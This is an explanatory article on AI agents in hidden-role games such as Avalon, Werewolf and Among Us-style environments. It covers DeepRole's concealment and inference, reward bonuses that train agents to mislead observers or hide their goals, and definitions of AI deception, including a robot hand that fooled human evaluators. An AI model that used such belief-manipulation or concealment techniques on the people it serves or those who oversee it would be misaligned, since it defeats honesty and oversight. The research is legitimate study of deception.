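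Merlin learns to hide in the same way. The Assassin makes the final guess about who Merlin is using beliefs computed from Merlin's strategy, so CFR makes less revealing votes more likely wherever they win more games.

Whitehouse's naive spy lacked this incentive because it was a spy in every game it simulated. In DeepRole's calculation, the opponents respond to the whole public belief, which includes role assignments where the player is loyal.

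The program also uses the public belief to estimate how its moves look to others. Serrino told MIT News that after a two-player mission fails, the bot will probably not propose the same team again, because the other players distrust it. A loyal player has the same reason to avoid that team, so a spy who avoids it is concealing their role.

Moravčík and colleagues quote John von Neumann, the founder of modern game theory, who thought that games were about "asking yourself what is the other man going to think I mean to do". DeepRole assumes that the other players expect it to follow the strategy it has just computed, but people may expect something else. If a spy plays a fail card 80% of the time but human opponents expect 20%, a success card lowers their suspicion only to 46%, not the 24% that DeepRole calculated.

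## What DeepRole's games against bots and people showed

Serrino and colleagues found that DeepRole did better than the other programs they tested in most line-ups. The evidence that it also did better than people is strong for games in which one person joined four copies of DeepRole, but much weaker for games in which one copy joined four people.

### The rival programs

Serrino and colleagues chose five opponents:

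| Program | How it chose its moves |
|---|---|
| Random | Picked any legal action with equal probability |
| LogicBot | Followed hand-written rules based on logical deduction |
| CFR | Used a strategy from 6 million iterations of CFR on a simplified Avalon |
| ISMCTS | Ran a single-observer tree search, 10,000 iterations per move |
| MOISMCTS | Ran a multiple-observer tree search, 10,000 iterations per move |

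The researchers based LogicBot's rules on their experience of playing Avalon with people. As a Resistance member, it picks a random role assignment that fits everything it has seen and proposes the players who are loyal in that assignment. It approves a team if the team members and the proposer are all loyal in such an assignment, or if it is the round's last proposal. As a spy, it proposes at random and votes the opposite way to the Resistance, so its votes reveal it as a spy to any opponent that tracks them.

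The CFR program distinguishes situations only by the player's role and what that role reveals, the round, the number of failed missions each player has been on, and how often a player has proposed a team that failed. It treats situations that differ only in how players voted as the same, so it can't learn anything from votes.

The tree-search programs were probably not the strongest available either. Whitehouse's spies had some success hiding their roles only after he gave them 40,000 simulations per decision and added self-determinizations, the worlds in which a spy pretends to be loyal. Serrino and colleagues used a quarter as many simulations and do not mention self-determinizations.

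### Testing one seat at a time

An agent's win rate depends heavily on who else is playing, so Serrino and colleagues fixed four of the five players and compared DeepRole with one of its rivals as the fifth. They did this with zero to four copies of DeepRole among the fixed four. They simulated more than 20,000 games for each group, enough to keep the standard error of a win rate to at most about 0.35 percentage points.

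DeepRole won more often than the rival in most of these comparisons, including all those in which at least two of the other four players were also DeepRole. It interprets other players' moves as if those players used its own strategy, which may explain why it did best among copies of itself.

### Which program would take over a population

The researchers then asked which program players would end up choosing if they could switch to whatever was winning. They used the replicator dynamic, a model from evolutionary biology in which a program's share of the population changes at the rate

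share × (its win rate − the average win rate).

Suppose half the population uses DeepRole and wins 52% of its games, while the other half uses LogicBot and wins 46%. DeepRole is above the 49% average, so its share grows. The win rates then change, because players meet different teammates and opponents. A mixture is an equilibrium of this larger game if no player would gain by switching. The starting mixtures that lead to a given equilibrium form its basin of attraction.

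In a population of DeepRole, LogicBot and the CFR program, everyone using DeepRole was the equilibrium with the largest basin of attraction. It was not the only equilibrium, so another program could prevail if it started with a large enough share. The tree-search programs were too slow for this three-way test, so Serrino and colleagues paired each of them with DeepRole alone. Everyone using DeepRole was the only equilibrium in each pairing.

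Two altered versions of DeepRole, tested by the same method, showed which of its parts mattered. The first replaced the win-probability layer with a layer like DeepStack's. The second also omitted the deduction step, which removes impossible role assignments from the belief. The full program was the strongest of the three and the second version was the weakest. Both parts therefore helped, although no version omitted only the deduction step.

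In a last comparison, versions of DeepRole that ran 10, 30 or 100 iterations of CFR before each move played one another. More iterations gave a larger basin of attraction, but each version was stable once everyone used it. For example, a newcomer running 100 iterations gained no advantage in a population running 10. Its strategy was presumably better in general, but it did not play the way its teammates expected. This matters for the human games because a person who joins four copies of DeepRole is also a newcomer among players with shared habits.

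### The games on ProAvalon.com

ProAvalon.com is a website where people play Avalon in groups of five to ten. Serrino and colleagues collected 2,189 five-player games there that mixed people and DeepRole agents. The people knew which players were bots and could freely use the site's public chat, but DeepRole did not send or read messages.

The published table compares a human and DeepRole in the fifth seat, first with four DeepRole agents and then with four humans. It gives win rates with standard errors, and counts in brackets:

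| Fifth player's role | DeepRole joins four DeepRole agents | Human joins four DeepRole agents | DeepRole joins four humans | Human joins four humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either | 46.9 ± 0.6% (7,500) | 38.8 ± 1.3% (1,451) | 60.0 ± 5.5% (80) | 48.1 ± 1.2% (1,675) |
| Resistance | 34.4 ± 0.7% (4,500) | 25.6 ± 1.5% (856) | 51.4 ± 8.2% (37) | 40.3 ± 1.5% (1,005) |
| Spy | 65.6 ± 0.9% (3,000) | 57.8 ± 2.0% (595) | 67.4 ± 7.1% (43) | 59.7 ± 1.9% (670) |

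The table counts games for the two mixed line-ups, but seats for the line-ups of five bots or five humans. The 7,500 bot seats come from 1,500 games, and the 1,675 human seats from 335 games. The mixed columns cover 1,531 games, and the table omits another 658 mixed games, which had two or three bots.

Accounts of DeepRole's games give different totals, probably because they count different sets of games. In their conference slides, Serrino and colleagues mention more than 1,500 games in mixed teams, which fits the 1,531. MIT announced that DeepRole had faced human players in more than 4,000 rounds. The 2,189 mixed games, the 1,500 among bots and the 335 among humans add up to 4,024, so MIT's figure appears to include games without humans and games without bots.

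Counting seats also distorts the standard errors. The three Resistance members in a game all win or all lose, so they should count as one result, not three. Recalculated by game, the standard error for either role is about 1.2 points in the games among bots and 2.7 in the games among humans. The overall win rates for these groups are more precise than the table's standard errors indicate, because either two or three of the five players win every game.

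### Did DeepRole outperform people?

Serrino and colleagues concluded that DeepRole outperformed human players as both a teammate and an opponent. MIT's announcement added that it did so "consistently". One peer reviewer of their paper called DeepRole the first method they knew of to surpass human performance in a multiplayer game with hidden actions.

In games with four humans, DeepRole won 60.0% of the time, while a human in the same seat won 48.1%. The difference of 11.9 points is about 2.1 standard errors, which looks like reasonable evidence, though DeepRole was also lucky with its roles. Spies win most games at this table size, and DeepRole was a spy in 43 of its 80 games (54%), when the expected share is 40%. Random dealing produces an excess this large only about 1% of the time.

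The published comparison does not correct for this, but the table contains enough information to do so. If DeepRole had been a spy in 40% of its games and kept the same win rate in each role, its overall win rate would have been

0.6 × 51.4% + 0.4 × 67.4% = 57.8%.

DeepRole's lead over humans then falls to 9.7 points, or 1.7 standard errors. Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about one time in eleven. DeepRole won 48 of 80 games, and a player with the human win rate in each role would have won about 41.

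The next table shows the same calculation for both line-ups, with the corrected standard errors. Its figures are recalculations and do not appear in the paper.

| DeepRole's lead over a human | Joining four humans | Joining four DeepRole agents |
|---|---|---|
| As Resistance | 11.1 points (1.3 standard errors) | 8.8 points (4.6) |
| As spy | 7.7 points (1.0) | 7.8 points (3.3) |
| Both, with a 40% share of spy roles | 9.7 points (1.7) | 8.4 points (6.8) |

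The leads are about the same size in both columns. DeepRole may well have been better than the average person in games with humans too, but 80 games are too few to establish this. A lead of 9.7 points would need roughly 260 games to reach three standard errors.

MIT quoted Jack Serrino, the first author, as saying that "bots are better partners" and that replacing a human teammate with a bot should raise a team's win rate. The evidence for this on a Resistance team otherwise made up of people is 37 games, of which DeepRole's side won 19. At the human win rate, it would have won about 15.

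In Avalon games with four DeepRole agents, a fifth copy clearly did better than a person, but it is less clear that DeepRole was the better player. The four bots interpreted the fifth player's moves as if that player were using DeepRole's strategy, which suited another copy better than a human. The person also had nobody to talk to because the bots ignored the chat, so being good at arguing or at noticing weak arguments didn't help.

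Conversation mattered in games with four humans, and it could have helped or hurt DeepRole. The humans could agree on a plan in the chat without DeepRole knowing, and DeepRole could not answer accusations. But a silent spy cannot contradict itself, and the humans knew DeepRole was a bot, so they could not expect it to explain itself. Serrino and colleagues describe the people on the site as avid players but could not measure their skill.

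### What DeepRole could infer about people

Serrino and colleagues recorded the probability that DeepRole assigned to the real pair of spies during the games. When DeepRole played with four humans as a Resistance member, this probability rose quickly towards certainty in games where three missions succeeded. In games where three missions failed, DeepRole had often not identified the spies.

Cause and effect are hard to separate here, because a player who knows who the spies are can keep them off missions. In another test, DeepRole only observed games among humans, so its conclusions could not affect the outcome. The researchers gave it the public moves from the perspective of one Resistance member. Its belief in the real pair of spies still increased as the games went on, and increased faster in games where three missions succeeded. DeepRole could therefore infer a good deal about people's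 roles from their votes, proposals and mission results, even though it had learned only from its own solved examples and could not read what they said.

### Merlin's rejections and the Assassin's guess

Some players posted videos of their games with DeepRole, along with commentary. Serrino and colleagues chose two of these games to describe as illustrations, so the examples show what DeepRole could do but not how often it did it.

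In one game, a human played an ordinary Resistance member and DeepRole played Merlin, the Resistance member who knows from the start who the spies are. The first two missions failed and the third succeeded, by which point the human had worked out who the spies were. One more failure would have lost the game for the Resistance. When players proposed teams for the last two missions, DeepRole kept rejecting teams that both it and the human knew contained no spies. The human didn't know this teammate was Merlin and complained that it was missing the obvious. The players eventually approved the teams, both missions succeeded, and the Resistance won.

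Merlin loses little by rejecting a team while other proposals remain, because the same team can come up again. If the Assassin expects Merlin to approve safe teams, the rejection also makes this player look like someone other than Merlin. Serrino and colleagues say that Merlin rejected the teams on purpose "to seem ignorant". DeepRole's only goal was to win, and misleading the Assassin helps it do that. The vote also fooled a teammate, which is a risk for any Merlin who hides among people, since they may misjudge which side the player is on.

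In the other game, the human was Merlin instead and repeatedly proposed teams without spies, which few players could do unless they already knew the roles. The missions succeeded, but DeepRole, playing the Assassin, named the human as Merlin and the spies won. A random guess would have been right one time in three, so a single correct guess proves little. Still, the guess fits the way DeepRole works, because its own Merlin would avoid proposing only safe teams when the Assassin could notice the pattern.

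*Training an Assassin AI for The Resistance* (2022) proposes a different approach to the same game, combining general learning methods with some hand-chosen features. It notes that Serrino and colleagues claimed to build no knowledge of the game into DeepRole. But DeepRole's deduction step and win-probability layer both depend on the structure of Avalon, so the two approaches differ less than that claim suggests.

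### How well could anyone play?

Beating other players doesn't show how close a program is to the best possible play. A better benchmark is the win rate the Resistance can guarantee, which Carminati and colleagues calculated for games with private messages.

Their method replaces every player with two, one who acts if the player is on the majority's side and one who acts if the player is on the minority's. Both act under the same name, so the others see what a player did but not which of the two did it. This turns a game with hidden roles into a contest between two fixed teams. The value of the game is

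max over x of min over y of u(x, y),

where x is a joint strategy for the majority, y is a joint strategy for the minority, and u is the majority's expected payoff.

The value depends on how players can communicate. Carminati and colleagues give the example of a game where one of n players is secretly an adversary and everyone picks 0 or 1 at once. The majority wins only if all the choices match. Without messages, the majority's best chance of winning is 1/2^(n−1), or 1/16 for five players. Public messages do not help, because the adversary hears them too. If each pair of players has a private channel, the chance rises to 1/(n+1), or 1/6 for five players.

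Efficient calculation requires private channels, which let the Resistance imitate a trusted mediator. It also requires that the spies make up less than half the players and act as though one person controlled them. This last condition makes no difference in five-player Avalon, where the spies know each other's roles and can do no better by coordinating further.

In DeepRole's version of Avalon, the Resistance can win two-thirds of games by using the mediator. Merlin privately tells the mediator which three players are loyal. The spies can also pose as Merlin and name other teams, so the mediator receives at most three different teams, one of which is right. The mediator sends players from one of these teams on missions until a mission fails, then moves on to the next. Each failure rules out one of at most two wrong teams, so at least three of the five missions succeed. The mediator chooses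 missions based only on which teams were named, not on who named them, so the Assassin learns nothing about Merlin and has to guess among three players, which fails two times in three.

Without Merlin, the mediator has no information to start from. There are ten possible loyal teams, and the mediator can try three before the spies have won three missions, which gives the lower figure of 30%. Carminati and colleagues note that Paul Christiano had already found both values by hand in 2018. They also computed exact values for five-player games with further roles:

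| Special roles | Resistance passes three missions | Assassin then identifies Merlin | Resistance wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | – | 30.0% |
| Merlin | 100% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Merlin, and one spy hidden from Merlin | 66.9% | 38.7% | 41.0% |
| Merlin, and both spies hidden from Merlin | 50.0% | 44.4% | 27.8% |
| Merlin, Percival, and spies Mordred and Morgana | 90.5% | 38.3% | 55.8% |

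Mordred is the spy hidden from Merlin. Percival, on the Resistance side, sees both Merlin and the spy Morgana but can't tell which is which. In the versions with a hidden spy, the Resistance's best plan gives the Assassin some information about Merlin. DeepRole's version is the only one in which the Resistance can make full use of Merlin's knowledge without revealing anything.

Private messages also make the calculation much smaller. The mediator can dictate every team, so the proposals and votes don't matter. After further simplifications, DeepRole's version has only about 15,000 possible endings.

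### How far DeepRole may be from optimal play

When all five players were DeepRole, the Resistance won 34.4% of games, about half the two-thirds win rate that Carminati and colleagues calculated. Some of that gap exists because the agents did not talk to each other, and some may come from weak play, but nobody knows how much each contributes.

The two-thirds is also an upper bound for a silent Resistance, because players who can send messages could choose to ignore them. For a lower bound, suppose the Resistance agrees before the game on three teams to try in order, and Merlin behaves like everyone else. The loyal team is among the three with probability 3/10, and the Assassin then guesses wrong with probability 2/3. This plan guarantees the Resistance 20% of games, so the best silent plan guarantees between 20% and 67%.

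DeepRole's Resistance cannot guarantee a win rate above about 34%, since DeepRole's own spies already limit it to that. Spies trained to exploit it might do better, but Serrino and colleagues did not train any. Depending on the true value, DeepRole could be close to the best silent play or more than 30 points below it.

The human games don't settle the question either. When humans played among themselves, the Resistance won 40.3% of games. They had a public chat to help them, but they faced human spies, who may have been weaker than DeepRole's. Carminati and colleagues could not establish whether any procedure finds the game's value in a finite time when players have unlimited computing power and can send only public messages. They consider this an important open problem because people usually have to talk in front of everyone.

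If players have limited computing power, public-key encryption could let them create private channels within a public chat, which could make the two-thirds achievable. But all the Resistance members would have to run the same protocol, and a bot playing with strangers has no guarantee that they will.

### Giving DeepRole a voice

Six years after DeepRole's release, West and Fendt (2025), in *An NLP Interface for Social AI Agents in The Resistance*, said its biggest limitation was that it did not talk to other players. They added a program called Avalocution, which sends messages to human players but does not read their replies. It can produce more than 1,000 statements by filling in about 100 sentence templates, such as "I know you're a spy".

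Each template has a confidence level. For example, a bot may tell a player "I know you're a spy" only if it puts the probability at 90% or more. It does not make statements it considers 100% certain, since these usually follow from mission results that everyone has seen. Among the remaining statements, Avalocution favours those that closely match the bot's confidence and add to what it has already said.

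The probabilities come from DeepRole's public belief, except that Avalocution removes every role assignment in which the speaker is a spy and rescales the rest, whatever the speaker's real role. Every bot therefore talks like an ordinary Resistance member, without using a spy's knowledge of its partner or Merlin's knowledge of the spies. This conceals the speaker's role, but it can also produce lies. If the public evidence against a loyal player is strong enough, a spy bot may accuse that player even though its role card shows that the accusation is false.

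West and Fendt surveyed people who had played against these bots. The answers supported their hypotheses that the bots would communicate directly and indirectly, behave like people and be enjoyable to play with. None of the hypotheses concerned winning, so the survey could not show whether speech made DeepRole a stronger player or a more successful spy.

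## Agents trained by reward to hide their role or to signal

DeepRole recalculated the other players' beliefs before every move, so its calculations included the advantage of looking loyal. An agent trained by reinforcement learning does no such calculation unless a programmer adds one. It learns to mislead others only if doing so increases its reward often enough for training to reinforce the behavior.

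In three environments from 2021 and 2022, agents trained by reward played hidden-role games where they could only move, shoot, vote or send symbols without agreed meanings. In one of these environments, Rescue the General, the designers directly rewarded an agent for misleading the others.

### Rescue the General

In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) modelled their game on Werewolf, Avalon and Among Us, a video game in which impostors hide among the crew of a spaceship. A blue team tries to rescue a general, a red team tries to kill him, and a green team has a separate goal.

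Blue players need to cooperate, but they don't know who is on their side. They also have limited vision, so players can act without being seen, and a brief encounter gives little evidence of which side someone is on. In Avalon, by contrast, everyone sees every vote and proposal.

### A bonus for being misjudged

Aitchison and colleagues called their method Bayesian belief manipulation. It adds an intrinsic reward, meaning an extra training reward for a kind of behaviour, to the points the agent earns in the game. The agent receives the bonus when its action makes an observer less confident of its true role. If the agent's true role is z and it takes action a, the method calculates

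ρ = P(a|z) / Σ P(r) P(a|r).

Here P(r) is the observer's current belief that the agent has role r, P(a|r) is the probability that a player with role r would take action a, and the sum is over all roles. By Bayes' rule, the observer's new belief in the true role is ρ times the old one. The bonus is −log ρ, which is negative if that belief rises and positive if it falls.

Suppose a blue player knows that the five other players are one red, one green and three blue. Before seeing anything, the blue player gives each of them a 0.2 probability of being red, 0.2 of being green and 0.6 of being blue. The table uses invented probabilities for each role to show the reward the red player would get for different actions.

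| Red's action | Probability if red | Probability if green | Probability if blue | ρ | Bonus | Observer's new belief that the player is red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3 | −1.10 | 60% |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.45 | +0.79 | 9% |
| Anything else | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.52 | +0.66 | 10% |

The observer expects an unknown player to take action A with probability 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.2. A red player takes it with probability 0.6, three times as often, so ρ is 3.

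If the observer sees every action and updates its belief each time, the logarithmic bonuses over a whole game add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the observer's first belief to its last. A red player who lowers the observer's belief from 20% to 5% collects a total of log 4, or 1.39, however the belief changed in between. The agent therefore can't build up a large total by raising suspicion and lowering it again.

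A single action can earn a large positive bonus, but the average is another matter. A red player who follows the probabilities in the table earns

0.6 × (−1.10) + 0.1 × 0.79 + 0.3 × 0.66 ≈ −0.38

per action. If the observer's expectations match how red really plays, the average can never rise above zero, whatever the numbers. It is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between red's behaviour and the behaviour the observer expects of an unknown player. It reaches zero only if red acts exactly as that unknown player would.

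The bonus therefore rewards concealment against a well-informed observer. A bluff earns something on average only if the observer is wrong about red's habits, for example if red takes action B more often than the observer expects red players to.

### What the bonus changed

Aitchison and colleagues compared red players trained without the bonus to red players trained with a bonus weight of 0.5, with four training runs for each. They measured red's mean score and the probability that blue players assigned to the other players' true roles, but did not report win rates.

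| Weight of the bonus | Red's mean score | Blue's probability for the true roles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.71 | 0.707 |
| 0.5 | −7.21 | 0.617 |

The bonus raised red's score by 1.5 points, although red still lost points on average. The comparison is small, with only four runs with the bonus and four without. Even if every run with the bonus had outscored every run without it, a split that complete, in either direction, would occur by chance one time in 35 if the bonus had no effect.

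An estimate based only on the number of players in each role would have given the true roles a probability of 0.659. Blue players' beliefs were more accurate than that when red had no bonus, so they had learned something from how others behaved. When red had the bonus, their beliefs were less accurate than the estimate, and they would have judged roles better by ignoring behaviour.

Concealment only deprives observers of information, so it cannot explain a result below the naive estimate. An observer with accurate expectations would not fall below that estimate on average. The blue players must have drawn wrong conclusions from what they saw, perhaps because their estimates lagged behind changes in red's play. An observer with more time to learn red's habits might have recovered.

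Without the bonus, the green player learned to deceive from the game's points alone, but the red player did not, even though both were in the same environment and had the same kind of training.

The method assumes an observer who knows how each role tends to act and updates by Bayes' rule, and people do not reliably do either. The agent must also estimate the observer's current beliefs, which it cannot see during play. Rescue the General includes a voting system, but the experiments did not use it, so suspicion could affect the red player only through what others did on the map. The results therefore do not show whether an agent trained this way would survive a vote.

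### Hiding a goal without a model of the observer

An earlier method avoids the need to know anything about the observer. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, trained an agent called Alice alone and only afterwards put her into a game with a second agent, Bob. Alice knows which of several goals carries the reward, and Bob has to infer it by watching her. Her training objective is

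expected reward + β × I,

where I is the mutual information between her goal and her actions, a measure of how much the actions reveal about the goal. With a positive β, Alice learns to signal her goal to a friend. With a negative β, she learns to hide it from a rival.

For example, suppose Alice's goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. If she first steps towards it 90% of the time, that step carries 0.37 nats of information about the goal. Reducing this to 60% lowers the information to 0.02 nats, but she reaches the goal more slowly. β determines how much delay she accepts for secrecy. In two simple games, Bob earned less when Alice had trained to hide her goal and more when she had trained to reveal it.

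If the mutual information is zero, no observer, however clever, can guess the goal better than chance. That makes the method robust, but it also limits what Alice can learn. Zero is the lowest possible value, so she gets no extra reward for making Bob confident of the wrong goal. Bayesian belief manipulation does reward this, because it is based on a particular observer's beliefs and gives more reward the further they move from the truth.

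### Signals with no fixed meaning

The AIWolf contest gave its agents a list of messages with agreed meanings, such as a claim to be the seer. In *RLupus*, Brandizzi, Grossi and Iocchi (2021) let agents invent their own signals instead. Their version of Werewolf has only villagers and werewolves, with no seer to supply facts. Before voting, players send signals that everyone can observe but that have no meaning at the start of training.

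A signal is a row of numbers. Its length L is how many numbers it contains, and its range R is how many values each number can take, so a player has R^L possible signals. A length of zero means no communication. In a village of nine, one number with two values gives two signals, too few to identify a particular player. One number with nine values is enough to identify anyone, and two such numbers give 81 signals.

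Brandizzi and colleagues tested villages of 9, 16 and 21 players and found that a signal greatly increased the villagers' chance of winning. The benefit did not simply grow with the size of the channel, probably because the villagers have to settle on a use for each signal through trial and error. With 81 signals, each one comes up rarely, so the villagers need more games to agree on how to respond to it.

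They did not analyse what the signals came to mean, so it is unclear why the signals helped. They might have helped villagers recognise werewolves, or might equally have helped them vote together. Voting together is useful even when villagers cannot identify the werewolves, because werewolves know one another and can combine their votes, while villagers who choose independently split theirs.

Brandizzi and colleagues trained only the villagers. The werewolves followed a fixed, hand-written policy that did not use the channel to mislead anyone. The experiment therefore tested whether villagers could learn to cooperate against an opponent that never adapted, not whether werewolves would learn to send false signals.

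In a follow-up, *Emergent Password Signalling in the Game of Werewolf* (2022), Lipinski, Sobey and colleagues let the agents communicate over several rounds in the same environment. The agents settled on a single word as a password, which showed the villagers who the werewolves were.

Carminati and colleagues' definition rules out this trick by letting the minority respond to the majority's plan. A werewolf that kept learning could pick up the password within a few games and send it too. The signal would then stay useful only if the villagers could change the password faster than the werewolves could copy it.

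### Hidden Agenda

In *Hidden Agenda*, Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022), most of them at DeepMind, built a game in which both sides learn. Four Crewmates and one Impostor share a two-dimensional spaceship. The Crewmates collect fuel cells from rooms in the corners and deposit them in the centre. The Impostor knows everyone's role and carries a short-range beam that freezes a Crewmate for the rest of the game. The beam must recharge after each shot.

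Each player sees an area of 11 by 11 squares, mostly in front of them, on a map of 40 by 31. A vote begins after 200 time steps, or as soon as an active Crewmate outside the beam's range sees the Impostor fire. All active players then move to a voting room for 25 steps. At each step they can vote for someone or abstain, and they see how everyone voted on the step before. Only the final votes count, and a player who receives at least half of them goes to jail and takes no further part.

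The Crewmates win if they deposit enough fuel or jail the Impostor. The Impostor wins when only one Crewmate remains active. The game is a draw after 3,000 steps.

Each player gains 4 points if their side wins and loses 4 if it loses. Kopparapu and colleagues added smaller rewards to speed up learning. A player gets 0.25 points for picking up or depositing a fuel cell, and the Impostor gets 1 point for freezing a Crewmate, who loses 1. The Impostor gets no reward for being mistaken for a Crewmate.

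If anything, these rewards favour freezing Crewmates over deceiving them. An Impostor who wins by freezing three Crewmates earns 4 + 3 = 7 points. One who freezes a single Crewmate and gets the others to jail two more by mistake also wins, but earns only 5.

### Three outcomes of the same training

Kopparapu and colleagues trained two kinds of agent, ten times each, for a billion time steps per run. The first used the standard A3C method, in which one part of the network chooses actions and another part, the critic, estimates how well the game is going. The second, the Hidden-Agenda Agent, added to this method. Its critic received every player's role and distance during training, and the network was also trained to predict roles from its own memory of the game. The agent had no access to the true roles when it played.

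The runs ended in three different ways, according to how most games were won:

| Agent | Crewmates win by voting | Crewmates win by refuelling | Impostor wins by freezing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Hidden-Agenda Agent | 3 | 2 | 5 |

If the additions made no difference, a gap this large in the number of Impostor-dominated runs would arise only about 3% of the time. Practice at predicting roles therefore probably helped the Crewmates, but they still lost half of the runs.

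Kopparapu and colleagues call the three outcomes equilibria but note that they are not equilibria in the game-theoretic sense. Nobody showed that the losing side had no better strategy. Once one side wins quickly and almost every time, the other side rarely sees successful play to learn from. For example, an Impostor that the Crewmates catch at every vote may never discover that it could have hidden.

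In runs that the Crewmates came to win, their predictions of roles improved early in training. By the end, predictions were about equally accurate across runs with all three outcomes. Kopparapu and colleagues presume that the Impostor had become better, but this pattern is weak evidence that it learned to look like a Crewmate, because the same pattern could appear if the Crewmates had caught up in runs that the Impostor came to win.

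The training arrangement also caused difficulty because one network always played the Impostor and the same four always played the Crewmates, with only the colours of their avatars changing between games. The Crewmates could therefore learn to recognise the Impostor by quirks in how it moved, even ones unrelated to sabotage, so it had to hide those as well as its intentions. This knowledge might be useless to the Crewmates against an unfamiliar Impostor.

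*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) includes Hidden Agenda in a collection of more than 50 environments intended to expose this problem. Agents can practise in an environment without limit, but they are tested with players they have never met. Designers can also give players different roles, which an earlier version did not fully support.

### Votes as messages

The Crewmates could communicate only through their votes, but in runs where they won by refuelling, they learned to vote together. Over ten games, Kopparapu and colleagues measured the distances between players and compared their final votes. The Crewmates formed two pairs, and the players in each pair tended to vote alike. People who play Among Us also work in pairs, because if the impostor attacks one partner, the other can report it. However, partners who stay close see much the same events, so they could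 vote alike without either informing the other.

In one game that Kopparapu and colleagues also describe, the orange Impostor stayed close to the pink Crewmate and tried to freeze them but missed. The shot started a vote, and the other players seem not to have known which of the two had fired. Most votes went to orange or pink, and the group finally jailed pink. This required votes from three of the five active players, so at least two Crewmates voted against a fellow Crewmate.

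The Impostor then followed the green Crewmate, fired and missed again. In the second vote, green voted against the Impostor at almost every step. The Impostor voted first against green and later against the blue Crewmate, who was wasting a vote on pink, already in jail. Near the end, the purple Crewmate switched to voting against the Impostor. Only four players were still active, so the votes of green and purple were enough to vote the Impostor out.

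The first vote was not necessarily a successful frame-up, because the Impostor had missed a shot at close range and confusion would have followed whether or not it had learned to cause any. When it later switched its vote from green to blue, it may have been trying to join an easier accusation, or the change may have been uninformed. Kopparapu and colleagues offer their account as an interpretation after the event, and one game is not enough to tell which reading is right.

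### Paying for deception or only for winning

Lies were hard to learn from wins and losses in Werewolf because the final result did not show which move had mattered. A direct bonus solves this problem because the agent receives it immediately after the action that misled someone. This may be why the red player learned to deceive only with the bonus.

A bonus for keeping others mistaken gives the agent a second aim. If the bonus is weighted heavily enough, the agent would give up points in the game to earn it. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, describes this trade-off in what it calls deceptive reinforcement learning, where the training objective itself includes manipulating an observer's beliefs. The survey says that an agent trying to convince an observer of an entirely false goal often has to sacrifice some genuine reward in the short term. It distinguishes such agents from those whose deception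 is an incidental by-product of learning.

Training can also reward the skills behind deception rather than deception itself. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) rewarded agents for correctly predicting other agents' beliefs. They tested this in a game where a team tries to stay near a target without revealing to an adversary which of two landmarks is the target.

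| Agents with the prediction reward | Team's mean reward | Adversary's mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| The team | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| The adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

In all three versions, both sides also learned to state their own beliefs about the target. Each side did better when it had the prediction reward. Team members with the reward sometimes swapped landmarks during a game, which could confuse the adversary. Oguntola and colleagues call the results preliminary because they come from five training runs per version in one simple game. The reward favours any situation in which others' beliefs are easy to predict, including but not limited to those in which the adversary has been fooled.

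When agents are rewarded only for winning, deception is harder to recognise because the same behaviour may serve another purpose. In some Hidden Agenda runs, the Impostor learned to freeze only isolated Crewmates. This could be concealment, since nobody else sees the beam, but it also avoids the immediate vote that a witnessed shot triggers, which interrupts the Impostor's attack. Removing that rule and holding votes only every 200 steps could help distinguish the two explanations. If the Impostor still waited for Crewmates to be alone, it would more probably be avoiding witnesses because of what they might later believe.

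## In what sense these agents deceived

Whether these agents deceived anyone depends on the definition of deception, which researchers often leave open. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) reports that 39% of the 18 papers in its review of deceptive algorithms for games gave no formal definition. Philosophers usually require an intention to mislead. Some AI researchers consider only behaviour and its effects, while others have defined intention so that programmers can test a program for it.

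### Intending a false belief

James Mahon's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), gives the traditional definition. To deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. The deceiver does not have to say anything. In an example from Kant, someone packs a bag as if for a holiday to catch a thief. An attempt that convinces nobody is not deception.

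To lie, in the traditional sense, is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement is a lie even if nobody believes it. A statement needs signs with an agreed meaning, such as words or Morse code, so the messages in the AIWolf contest count as statements, but votes and mission cards do not.

Under the traditional definition of lying, a werewolf program that falsely claims to be the seer is not lying, though its claim looks like a lie. The definition requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false, and it is unclear whether a program believes anything. The speaker must also be addressing someone they take to be a person, though some philosophers reject this condition. Mahon names robots among the listeners to whom one cannot lie, and all the listeners in the contest were programs. The definition does allow lying to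 people through a machine, so a programmer whose werewolf plays against people may be lying to them.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists role play, jokes, fiction and plain error as ways to say something false without lying. A villager program that sincerely names the wrong player as a werewolf is making an error. Role play is a weaker excuse for a false claim to be the seer, even though the claim is part of a game. A theatre audience knows that an actor's lines are fiction, but the village hears the same message from the real seer and has to decide whom to believe.

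Negotiation is a closer parallel. The philosopher Thomas Carson argues that two hardened negotiators who misstate their limits are not lying, because neither guarantees that such statements are true. By that reasoning, a false seer claim would not be a lie in a village where nobody trusted seer claims, but the real seer could not persuade anyone there either.

### Judging by behaviour

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception: A Survey of Examples, Risks, and Potential Solutions*, define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others in order to achieve some outcome other than the truth. This definition does not require a program to have beliefs or goals. One of their examples is a simulated robot hand, trained on human approval, that hovered between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball, although it was not aware of the person watching.

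Under this definition, a rule-based werewolf deceives if its claims regularly lead others to false beliefs and help it win. The 2025 survey also called *AI Deception* adds that the outcome must benefit the system. An agent in the possessed role that lies and gets itself voted out still meets this condition, because it wins if the werewolves do.

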